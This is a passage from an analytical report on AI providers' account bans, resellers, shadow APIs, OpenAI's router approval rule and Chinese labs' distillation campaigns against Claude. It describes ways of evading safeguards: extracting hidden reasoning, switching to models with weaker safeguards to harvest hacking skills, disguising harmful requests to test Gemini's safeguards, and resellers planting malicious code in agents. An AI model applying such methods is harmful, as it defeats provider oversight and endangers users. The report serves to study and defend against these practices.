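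Companies exchange "indicators", which are traces that others can search for in their own records. Anthropic published several from the dating case, including web domains, a network address and the names of the apps. It reserved the details about app-store publishers for Apple and Google.

Indicators like these go out of date quickly. An operator can abandon a domain or rent a different server, so a network address may belong to someone innocent within months. Information about methods or the organization behind the accounts probably stays useful longer, but it is harder to turn into an automatic block. A company that receives a name also has to decide how far to trust a competitor's investigation. If every provider acted on the same tip without checking it, one company's mistake could lock a customer out of all of them.

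### When the rule-breaker is a paying customer

A provider loses future sales whenever it bans a paying customer. The best public evidence of how much money is at stake is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its initial public offering. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimates in the filing that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. The estimate covers revenue that Anthropic recorded before it limited or ended those customers' access.

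EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) put total revenue for the nine months at $33.242 billion, citing an amended filing of 2 November. The flagged customers therefore brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

The $2 billion estimate covers money Anthropic had already earned from customers it restricted. It shows that those customers had been worth a great deal to the company, but it does not measure how much future revenue Anthropic will lose through enforcement. Some of the customers may return through new accounts, as the company warned, and others may have only had their access limited. The estimate also leaves out offenders Anthropic has not found, and it may include legitimate work by customers who broke a rule in another part of their business.

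A high percentage could result from either strong or weak enforcement. Suppose one provider catches 100 offenders after each has spent $100,000, and another catches ten after each has spent $1 million. Both would report $10 million in revenue from rule-breakers, but the first caught more of them and stopped each one sooner. Judging Anthropic's willingness to enforce its rules would require knowing how long it waited between suspecting a customer and acting, which the published figure doesn't show. The company said that finding violations takes time and that it expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September, so it was working with weaker systems for most of the nine months.

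The filing does not identify the customers either. This matters because, according to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue over the same period, or 5% each on average. Cutting off one of those five would be a very different test of the company's willingness to enforce its rules from cutting off thousands of small resellers that together bring in 5%.

In 2026, Anthropic could afford to ban customers who broke its rules. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, more than twice the highest estimate of its revenue from rule-breakers over nine months. It was also short of computing capacity and bought extra at higher prices. A provider that is short of capacity can sell a banned customer's share to someone else, so it loses less from a ban than the customer was paying.

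That could change if demand weakens. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, largely for computing, and must pay most of it regardless of demand. Kahn (2026) warned in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments could squeeze its margins if growth slows. If computing capacity were unused, each ban would reduce the company's profit by almost the full value of the lost sales. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November (Bercea, *Anthropic IPO*), so investors will now see any drop in revenue every quarter.

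A provider's financial incentive to ignore a violation also depends on the offence. Anthropic has a commercial reason to ban a competitor that copies Claude, however much it pays, because the copying threatens Anthropic's future sales. A scammer who pays on time and harms only strangers brings in revenue without threatening those sales, so the reasons to ban the scammer are legal risk, reputation and conscience. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law weigh its public purpose and the people its conduct affects alongside its shareholders' profits, but its directors still have a lot of room to decide how much revenue to give up.

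## New accounts, stolen keys and resellers

A banned user can get back to the same model in at least four ways: opening a new account, using a stolen password or key, buying access from an unauthorized reseller, or signing up with a lawful intermediary that does not check its customers. A provider can act against all four, but doing so often harms someone other than the banned user.

### Fresh accounts and stolen keys

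Someone who opens an account in their own name, with their own bank card, bears the loss when the provider closes it. Large operators avoid that loss. Anthropic reports that the services that resell Claude set up thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. When Anthropic closes one of these accounts, the reseller loses little, but the owner of a stolen card still has to dispute the charges.

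Stricter sign-up checks also burden honest newcomers, who have to prove more about themselves to get the same access. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploit these routes most.

A stolen key works for anyone who has it and may cost the thief almost nothing, so c can be close to zero in the formula for what a ban adds to the price of an exchange. The main expense is finding keys, and software can do much of that. Anthropic tracked a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a program to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

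The account behind a stolen key also has a history of legitimate use, which may help the thief go unnoticed. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took AI keys during several break-ins. One hacker used a single key for about three weeks while breaking into a French retail chain, probing an identity service, and continuing to attack a nonprofit that had already been a victim.

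Once the provider cancels a stolen key, the owner's software stops working until someone installs a new key. The owner may also have to dispute charges for requests they never sent.

Microsoft sued over a larger scheme in a case that became public in January 2025. It accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of collecting login details that Microsoft customers had left exposed online, using them to get into AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and reselling the access. Microsoft said the group also gave buyers instructions for making harmful content, such as fake sexual images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in February the company named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

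Terminating accounts would have been a poor remedy because the accounts belonged to the victims. The lawsuit gave Microsoft control of the website and let it name the people it held responsible. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and an American court can do little to a defendant in Iran. Lawsuits therefore work better against a few large sellers of stolen access than against individual thieves with a single key.

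### Why people buy from resellers

Most resellers' customers have probably never lost an account. Anthropic's regional rules exclude users in China, Russia and Iran, who can't reach OpenAI's API directly either. Anyone there who wants these models must use an intermediary. Other customers find the official price too high or have no payment method the provider accepts.

Some of the best evidence about these customers comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "shadow APIs". These services sell access to proprietary models through the seller's own keys, get around regional limits, and don't disclose where their access comes from. The researchers began with code released alongside papers at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used a model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other public code for the same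 web addresses and found 17 services that had been used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, and peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers.

This method finds academics because they publish their code, and it can't measure how many companies or criminals use the same services. But it does show that resellers have many customers with ordinary reasons for using them.

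These customers make bans less effective. A reseller with thousands of paying customers has a steady income for replacing closed accounts, and a banned criminal can hide among them. Regional restrictions therefore probably help fund the networks that banned individuals use. Lifting the restrictions would shrink this market but not end it, because some buyers only want a discount.

Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, put the price of access through pooled accounts at 5% to 30% of the official price. It gave no source, but the range is close to the discounts Okta found on underground forums. On Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, one seller advertised unlimited use for 44.9 yuan a month, about $6. Such sellers pay for little of what they sell because they exploit free credits, use stolen accounts or split one subscription among several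 customers.

Low prices can also come from subsidies rather than theft. In May 2026, Justin Sun, founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, launched b.ai, which offers Claude, GPT, Gemini and Chinese models through a single key. Sun said the company would spend at least 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a day on subsidies. By early July, b.ai had more than 2 million users, according to Huxiu.

Zhang and colleagues found that some resellers charged the official price or more, presumably because customers who can't buy from OpenAI directly will pay extra for access.

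### A network of more than 20,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. The operator mixed requests from companies copying Claude with those of unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot. Such networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. Anthropic calls them "hydra clusters", after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads, because their operators replace accounts that Anthropic bans.

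A single ban has little effect on a network this size. If all 20,000 accounts carry the same traffic and Anthropic closes 1,000 of them in a day, the other 19,000 can make up for the loss by sending about 5% more requests each. The reseller's customers might not notice. Even closing a whole pool may only interrupt the traffic, as it did when Alibaba moved to its second pool.

If Anthropic manages to shut down a reseller, the reseller's customers lose access and perhaps prepaid credit. They have no contract with Anthropic, so they are in a weak position to appeal, and an anonymous seller is unlikely to refund them. Some knew they were evading the regional rules, but others may have believed the reseller was authorized.

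### Selling customers' conversations

Every request and reply passes through the reseller, which can save them. Those records are valuable to a company that wants to train a model to imitate Claude, and selling them could let the reseller offer access below cost.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought such records from data vendors. The records came from apps or routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude and sold them. Closing SenseTime's own accounts could not have cut off this supply, because other people had already asked the questions. SenseTime also used Claude directly for other parts of the work, such as writing software to prepare the records for training.

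Anthropic says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built its own reseller and ran it through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax set up the service to collect conversations for training.

The choice of models fits that explanation, but it would also fit an ordinary business that sells what Chinese customers can't buy directly and hides its owner to avoid a ban. Evidence that the conversations ended up in MiniMax's training data would be much stronger.

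A reseller's customers may be handing company code, passwords or private questions to a business they know nothing about, and banning the reseller would not get any of it back.

Some resellers attack their customers. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study that Huxiu summarizes, tested 28 paid services and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal Amazon cloud credentials the researchers planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. The danger is greatest for people who let an AI agent run code automatically, because the agent may act before anyone reads the reply.

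### Paying for one model and getting another

A reseller can also cheat by supplying a different model from the one it advertises. To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues audited three of the 17 services in their study, chosen because they were popular, open to the public and offered a wide range of models. Between September and December 2025 they tested eight models through each service. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the audit did not cover resold access to Claude.

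The researchers sent the same questions through each reseller and through the developer's official API and averaged the results over three runs. They tested all eight models on competition mathematics and advanced science, and three of them on medical and legal questions as well.

The largest gap was on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API but only about 37% through the resellers, a difference of up to 47.21 percentage points. On the legal test, the same model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. In mathematics and science, however, one of the three services stayed within 3 points of the official scores on average.

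The researchers then checked which model was answering. They used a technique called fingerprinting, which compares a model's replies to a fixed set of questions with the replies of known models. The fingerprint pointed to the wrong model in 11 of the 24 cases, or 45.83%. Three examples show how the resellers priced what they sold:

| Model advertised | Closest match | Reseller's price compared with the official price |
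|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | The same |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 9% higher |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 7 times as high |

Errors in the method are unlikely to explain all of this. When Zhang and colleagues tested fingerprinting on models they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged a correctly labeled model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average.

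In four of the 11 failures, including the one in the last row of the table, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same developer, so a failed test does not always mean that the customer got something worse.

Model swapping also does not seem to explain the 47-point gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers used the real model but turned its reasoning down or off to save money. The drops were almost identical at all three, so the services may share a supplier or a software fault. The audit could not establish the cause, so it doesn't show that the sellers cheated in this case.

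A buyer may find it hard to notice a swap. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% on the science test, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 45%, but only 3% on the mathematics test, where GPT-4o mini scored 14%. Someone who tried the service on a few easier questions could conclude it was genuine and then rely on it for work it can't do.

Paying more may not get buyers a more accurate service. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, but they had only 24 cases from three sellers and could easily have missed a modest relationship. A seller can also pass a test one day and switch models the next. Some services now use badges to claim that their models have passed verification, but buyers have no good way to check these claims.

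Customers have little recourse if something goes wrong. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. Zhang and colleagues advise buying from the official provider wherever possible, and otherwise testing a reseller's model before and during use. They also advise researchers to name the service in their papers.

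That advice matters especially for research on AI safety. In one test, the researchers disguised harmful requests to get past Gemini 2.5 Flash's safeguards and scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. The official model scored 0.90, and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Someone who used a reseller would have reported that the model was safer than it is.

Dishonest resellers may unintentionally make bans more effective. A banned hacker who pays a reseller for GPT-5 and gets a small open-weight model instead has not regained access to GPT-5.

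### OpenAI's approval rule

Some intermediaries are honest. A model router passes customers' requests to models from several providers, and an AI gateway does much the same, often for companies that want one entry point for all their AI use. OpenRouter, the best-known router, offers more than 300 models at the developers' own prices and charges a 5.5% fee when customers add credit, according to Huxiu. The payments company Stripe announced in August 2026 that it would buy OpenRouter.

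These services can still let a banned user back in if they don't check who is signing up. As with other third-party services, the provider may see only the router's key. It would then have to either tolerate one customer's misuse or cut off the router, and cutting it off would hurt the router's owners and all its other customers.

OpenAI now requires such services to get its approval before they offer its models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 20 November. The rule covers any service that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models. Apps that only use a model to run their own features, such as a travel site with a chatbot, are exempt.

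EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that approved intermediaries must have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, look into suspected misuse, deal with any problems and align their enforcement. Huxiu takes the last duty to mean that when one service bans a user, the others must refuse that user too. EconoTimes did not report such a requirement, and aligning enforcement could mean as little as sharing information about serious cases.

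OpenAI can also act against one end user instead of a whole service by using safety identifiers. A safety identifier is a code that an intermediary or app attaches to each request to show which user sent it. Each user's code stays the same, so OpenAI can link that person's requests without learning their name.

*Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, recommends these identifiers but does not require them. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that user's identifier. Otherwise, a run of high-risk requests may lead OpenAI to stop the developer's whole organization from using GPT-5. OpenAI first sends the developer a warning, then cuts off access if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days. According to the guide, OpenAI currently uses these blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

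Blocking an identifier spares the intermediary's other customers but can be harsh on the person blocked, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock identifiers. The block also works only if the intermediary stops that person from opening another account, so the intermediary now faces Douceur's problem of telling one person from many. Each intermediary also creates its own identifiers, so a person blocked at one may have a different identifier at another.

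Anonymous services will find these duties hardest to meet. Customers of b.ai can log in with a cryptocurrency wallet and pay without giving a name, and one person can have many wallets. Huxiu expects b.ai to either change its business substantially or stop offering GPT.

### Security or control over competitors

The security argument for OpenAI's rule is that a ban has little effect if the banned user can buy access to the same model from a router the next day. Routers can also identify their customers more easily than OpenAI can, because they handle the logins and payments. When routers identify individual users, OpenAI has less reason to punish everyone who shares a key.

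The rule will be less effective against unauthorized resellers, because people who already ignore OpenAI's ban on selling keys won't apply for approval or supply accurate identifiers. The reseller behind the orthopoxvirus grant application, for example, had good reason to hide how many customers shared its account. The rule could still hurt such sellers indirectly if OpenAI published a list of approved services, because buyers and payment companies would then know which sellers to avoid.

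For now, the main burden falls on lawful intermediaries, which raises a concern about competition. Routers make it easy to compare models and to switch from OpenAI to a rival, often by changing only the model's name in a request. OpenAI can now decide which routers may offer its models. It could delay approval for a router that steers customers elsewhere, or favour one that promotes GPT. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but its usage policies include no criteria for approval and no deadline for a decision.

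The cost of compliance will also favour large companies. OpenRouter can hire people to investigate misuse, while a router with two employees may struggle to. If the smaller router also offers Claude, it must apply Anthropic's regional restrictions too. The revised version of those restrictions took effect eight days before OpenAI's rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Huxiu suggests that approval could protect the big routers from new competitors. With fewer routers, OpenAI would find it easier to influence how customers choose between its models and other companies'.

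OpenAI has a reason to use this power sparingly, because if it refuses a router, it will lose many of that router's customers to the other models the router offers. The exemption for apps covers programming assistants that compete with OpenAI's own, which counts against the idea that the rule is mainly meant to suppress rivals.

The security case justifies requiring routers to investigate misuse and act on it, but not keeping the approval criteria unpublished. According to Huxiu, OpenAI has said that its enforcement will be consistent, proportionate and based on documented conduct and risk, and that it will reconsider restrictions when a service's behaviour improves. OpenAI has not explained how this will work. Published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and an independent appeal would make it much harder to use the rule to punish a router for sending customers to a competitor.

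## Copying by competitors: have bans stopped distillation?

Distillation is a good test of bans because Anthropic has published how many exchanges several campaigns collected and how many accounts some used. Bans interrupted these campaigns, but the companies running them came back. The first large drop in distillation that Anthropic has reported came in autumn 2026, after it made Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

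### The campaigns since 2025

The public dispute began in early 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model apparently built at a fraction of the usual cost. American technology shares plunged. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train R1, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

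OpenAI was still complaining about DeepSeek a year later. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) described a memo in which OpenAI warned US lawmakers about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

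Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It caught MiniMax while the company was still gathering data for an unreleased model. When a new version of Claude came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

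In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
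| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran for the full three months.

The five campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of these were training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already extracted. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research on model design. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. One of those customers, an IT operator working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry, sent a request that exposed live database passwords to an American company.

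### What the replacement accounts cost

For some campaigns, Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what bans added to the price of an exchange, using the same illustrative price of $10 per account as before:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Added cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | about 670 | 1.5 cents |
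| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | 3,500 | about 860 | 1.2 cents |
| Moonshot, customer requests over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | 18 cents |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 | 0.4 cents |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | about 270 | 3.7 cents |

The figure of 1.2 cents per exchange for Alibaba would be right only if every account had lasted a single day. If its first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts had handled all 151 million exchanges, or about 30,000 each, the added cost would have been 0.03 cents per exchange. Even 50,000 accounts would have added only a third of a cent. They would have cost $500,000 in total, compared with about $4.5 million for the exchanges themselves at 3 cents each.

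Moonshot's figure looks high because it covers only the customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude in one ten-day period. The accounts belonged to a proxy network, so their cost may have been spread across other traffic too.

A low number of exchanges per account could mean that Anthropic closed the accounts quickly, or that the operator spread its requests across many accounts to avoid notice. Data on how long the accounts lasted would help show which, but Anthropic has not published it for these campaigns. Either way, a cost of a few cents per exchange is unlikely to deter a company the size of Alibaba or Xiaomi.

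### Why the companies came back

The total rose from 16 million exchanges in the February report to about 190 million in the September one, but this does not show that copying grew twelvefold. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the September total and did not appear in the February report. It may have started later, or Anthropic may have missed it. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns in its February report, so outsiders cannot calculate a daily rate to compare. DeepSeek's 14 days in July may also have been its busiest.

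Better detection and different time windows could explain much of the rise, but not why DeepSeek and Moonshot were still distilling Anthropic's models. Deterrence failed for both companies, and for Xiaomi. Anthropic had named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February and had been closing accounts linked to them, yet DeepSeek's exchanges in one fortnight in July came to about 80 times its entire February figure. Xiaomi's campaign took place in March and April, soon after three other Chinese companies had made headlines for distillation.

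This is not surprising, because Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese-owned companies and DeepSeek therefore had no lawful account to lose. The threat of a ban may work much better on an American or European company with a large contract and a reputation to protect, but these figures don't count companies that decide not to copy Claude.

Bans did not keep the copiers out either. Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic closed the first. Just Security wrote that new accounts replaced those banned before February "within hours". In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) jointly warned about distillation by Chinese companies. They described systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and said the companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

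Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American laboratory's best model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. The other laboratory's model supplied most of the answers, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded them.

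Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public. Withholding a model from the public may therefore protect it better than banning accounts does, but it also keeps out nearly all honest customers.

### The defences of October 2026

Models like Claude work through a problem in writing before they answer. This written reasoning is especially valuable to a competitor copying the model, because it provides a worked solution to imitate as well as the final answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both hide the full reasoning from customers, but several laboratories found ways to extract it from Claude.

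Anthropic tested how much more a model gains from training on Claude's complete reasoning than on summaries of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a model trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. Training on only the summaries gave a score of 71.8%.

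How much the summaries protect Claude depends on the model's score before training, which the article does not give. If that score was 70%, replacing the full reasoning with summaries removed most of the benefit of copying. If it was 50%, a copier using only the summaries would still get more than two-thirds of the improvement.

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted the company's more specific measure, the number of reasoning tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that distillers extract.

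One of the new defences limits what customers can do with Claude's hidden reasoning. Software that uses Claude sends the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, accounts opened since 31 August cannot change earlier parts of a conversation around that reasoning when they use certain models. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. On two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to all API accounts.

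On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. This makes a ban more damaging, because a banned distiller will find it harder to continue saved conversations from a new account.

Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block requests that try to extract reasoning, and it sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. At 850 exchanges a day, replacing an account after two hours adds about 14 cents to the cost of each exchange. An operator could reduce that by sending requests faster.

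Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. This can raise a copier's costs even if no account closes. If each request costs p and the provider blocks a share b of them, then

cost per successful request = p / (1 − b)

If each request costs 3 cents, each successful one costs 30 cents when 90% are blocked and $3 when 99% are blocked. These figures may be too high because they assume that a blocked request costs as much as an answered one, even though Claude never writes a reply to it. The charges also matter little to someone using a stolen card.

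### What honest developers pay

The classifier's stated false-positive rate is below 0.1%, which normally means it wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. Even at this low rate, a developer who sends a million legitimate requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked and still be charged for them.

When attacks are rare, many of the blocked requests can also be legitimate, even if the false-positive rate is low. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches every attempt but wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 1,000 attempts and 999 legitimate requests, so about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. A single blocked request would be poor evidence for closing an account, but a long run of them would be much stronger.

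Some developers also have to change their software. Many programs shorten a long conversation to save money, add reminders, or change the tools that Claude can use partway through a task. With preserved thinking, these edits can cause an error unless the developer adopts Anthropic's replacements for them or lets Claude continue without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping the reasoning can make Claude produce significantly more text, which the developer has to pay for.

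Wallstreetcn reported that Anthropic had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million.

### How much of the fall came from bans

Anthropic has not said how much of the fall in distillation came from closing accounts rather than from its other defences. The timing suggests that the other defences caused most of it. Anthropic was already banning distillers' accounts by February, but the largest known campaigns came later, and distillation fell after the restrictions on reasoning were introduced. But Anthropic was also closing some accounts within two hours, and it says the restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts make each ban harder to get around.

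Anthropic could separate these effects better, for example by comparing extraction through older and newer accounts on Fable 5.1, where preserved thinking applies only to accounts opened since 31 August. If extraction fell just as much through the older accounts, more of the drop should be attributed to faster bans or the classifier. Distillers may have chosen older accounts to avoid the new rule, which would skew the comparison, but it would still be more informative than a single figure for the whole platform.

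Anthropic itself estimated the size of the fall. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic concedes that no highly skilled and determined attacker has yet tried to defeat all the defences together, and that it can't say how long the results will last.

The estimate also measures how much reasoning distillers extracted, not how good their models became. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the copier trains its model further. A 99% fall in stolen reasoning may therefore reduce the benefit of copying by much less than 99%.

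Copiers can also turn to less protected models, as Anthropic warned could happen unless other companies build similar defences. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity dated from the first week of July, before Anthropic introduced preserved thinking, so Anthropic's newest restrictions did not cause the campaign.

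Bans also don't reach companies that buy other people's conversations, as SenseTime did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thought that direct attacks might be simple to stop but that the use of bought conversations would be much harder to prevent. Hiding the full reasoning helps here, because resellers never receive it and so can't sell it.

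### How much distillation matters

The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI development, and makes their models faster and cheaper to build. CNAS, an American think tank, argues that copying each new generation of models gives China lasting gains just as AI may begin to speed up AI research (CNAS, 2026).

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical about how much distillation helps and treats the number of exchanges as a crude measure of the benefit. One exchange can be a short answer or a long piece of programming, and a million repetitive answers may teach a model less than a few thousand well-chosen ones. Chinese laboratories also have their own researchers, data and chips.

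Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax quickly switched to the newest Claude model, which suggests that both companies find Claude's output useful. But this doesn't show how much worse their models would have been without it. To find that out, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's replies and compare the two. Anthropic's SWE-bench test comes close, but both scores it reported are for models that learned from Claude.

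Anthropic says its research found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, the remaining 1% to 10% could still matter. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's shrank by 90%, about 15 million exchanges would be left, almost as many as the three laboratories in the February report collected in total. Some campaigns are much smaller. Lawfare, a national security law website, mentions a 100,000-query attack on Google's Gemini.

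A late ban is less useful, since the copier may already have enough data. But old data loses value as better models come out. MiniMax's switch suggests that copiers want each new release and so need continuing access. A provider that closes accounts quickly can therefore make its newest model harder to copy.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has argued that distilled models are less impressive than they look. In an April memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the result. This seems to conflict with the claim that distillation threatens America's lead. Both could be true if copied models do well on familiar tasks and fail on new ones, but Kratsios also had a reason to discourage the copiers.

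Anthropic also has an interest in this debate. It supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress doesn't show the limits have failed, because that progress depends in significant part on American models. It adds that copying on this scale requires advanced chips. In TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, Austin Horng-En Wang of the RAND research institute suggested that Anthropic may have published its February accusations partly to build a case against selling China more chips. The accusations may still be true, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

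The three agencies provide some of that evidence. Anthropic's September report lists five of the six companies they name, all except StepFun, and two they do not name, Xiaomi and SenseTime. It is unclear how much of the agencies' information came from the American AI companies, so their warning may not be fully independent.

### China's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

China's foreign ministry rejected the White House's April accusation as "slander", according to an Ars Technica report relayed in 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*. Martindale reported in September that China had threatened countermeasures if America tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Neither response addresses the number of accounts or the traffic that Anthropic described.

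At least one official accusation also deserves caution. In July, a senior White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic's September report described a large Moonshot campaign, but the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went overwhelmingly to Opus. The report therefore gives the White House's claim little support, though it doesn't rule it out.

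Johnson also noted that who owns the data in AI systems is a contentious question. American companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company with that history can't easily argue that training on someone else's text without permission is always theft.

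But the charge of hypocrisy does not excuse everything the copiers did. The owners of stolen cards did nothing to deserve being billed, and Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers never agreed to have their files sent to Anthropic. Anthropic's complaint is much stronger about fraud and hidden transfers of private data than about learning from Claude's answers.

### Would a court enforce the ban on competing models?

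OpenAI and Anthropic can close a copier's account without going to court, but they would need a court to collect damages or stop the copier from selling its model, and that would be much harder.

The first difficulty is showing that the copier agreed to the contract. When a reseller opens an account under a false name, the laboratory behind it may never have accepted the terms. Anthropic would also struggle to base a contract claim on the conversations that SenseTime bought. Most of the accused companies are in China, where an American judgment may be hard to enforce.

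The provider would then have to prove its loss. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the American response to distillation, notes that trade-secret claims face a similar problem because it is hard to connect a model's outputs to a competitor's abilities. A model trained on many sources has no record of which skills came from which source.

Copyright law may limit contract claims too. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected an attempt by X, formerly Twitter, to enforce its terms against a company that scraped public posts. The judge reasoned that X did not own its users' posts and could not use its terms to create a private copyright system for them. AI providers face a similar objection because they generally give customers whatever rights exist in a model's output. But Claude's replies, unlike public posts, are available to a customer only through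 the service, so another court might well decide differently.

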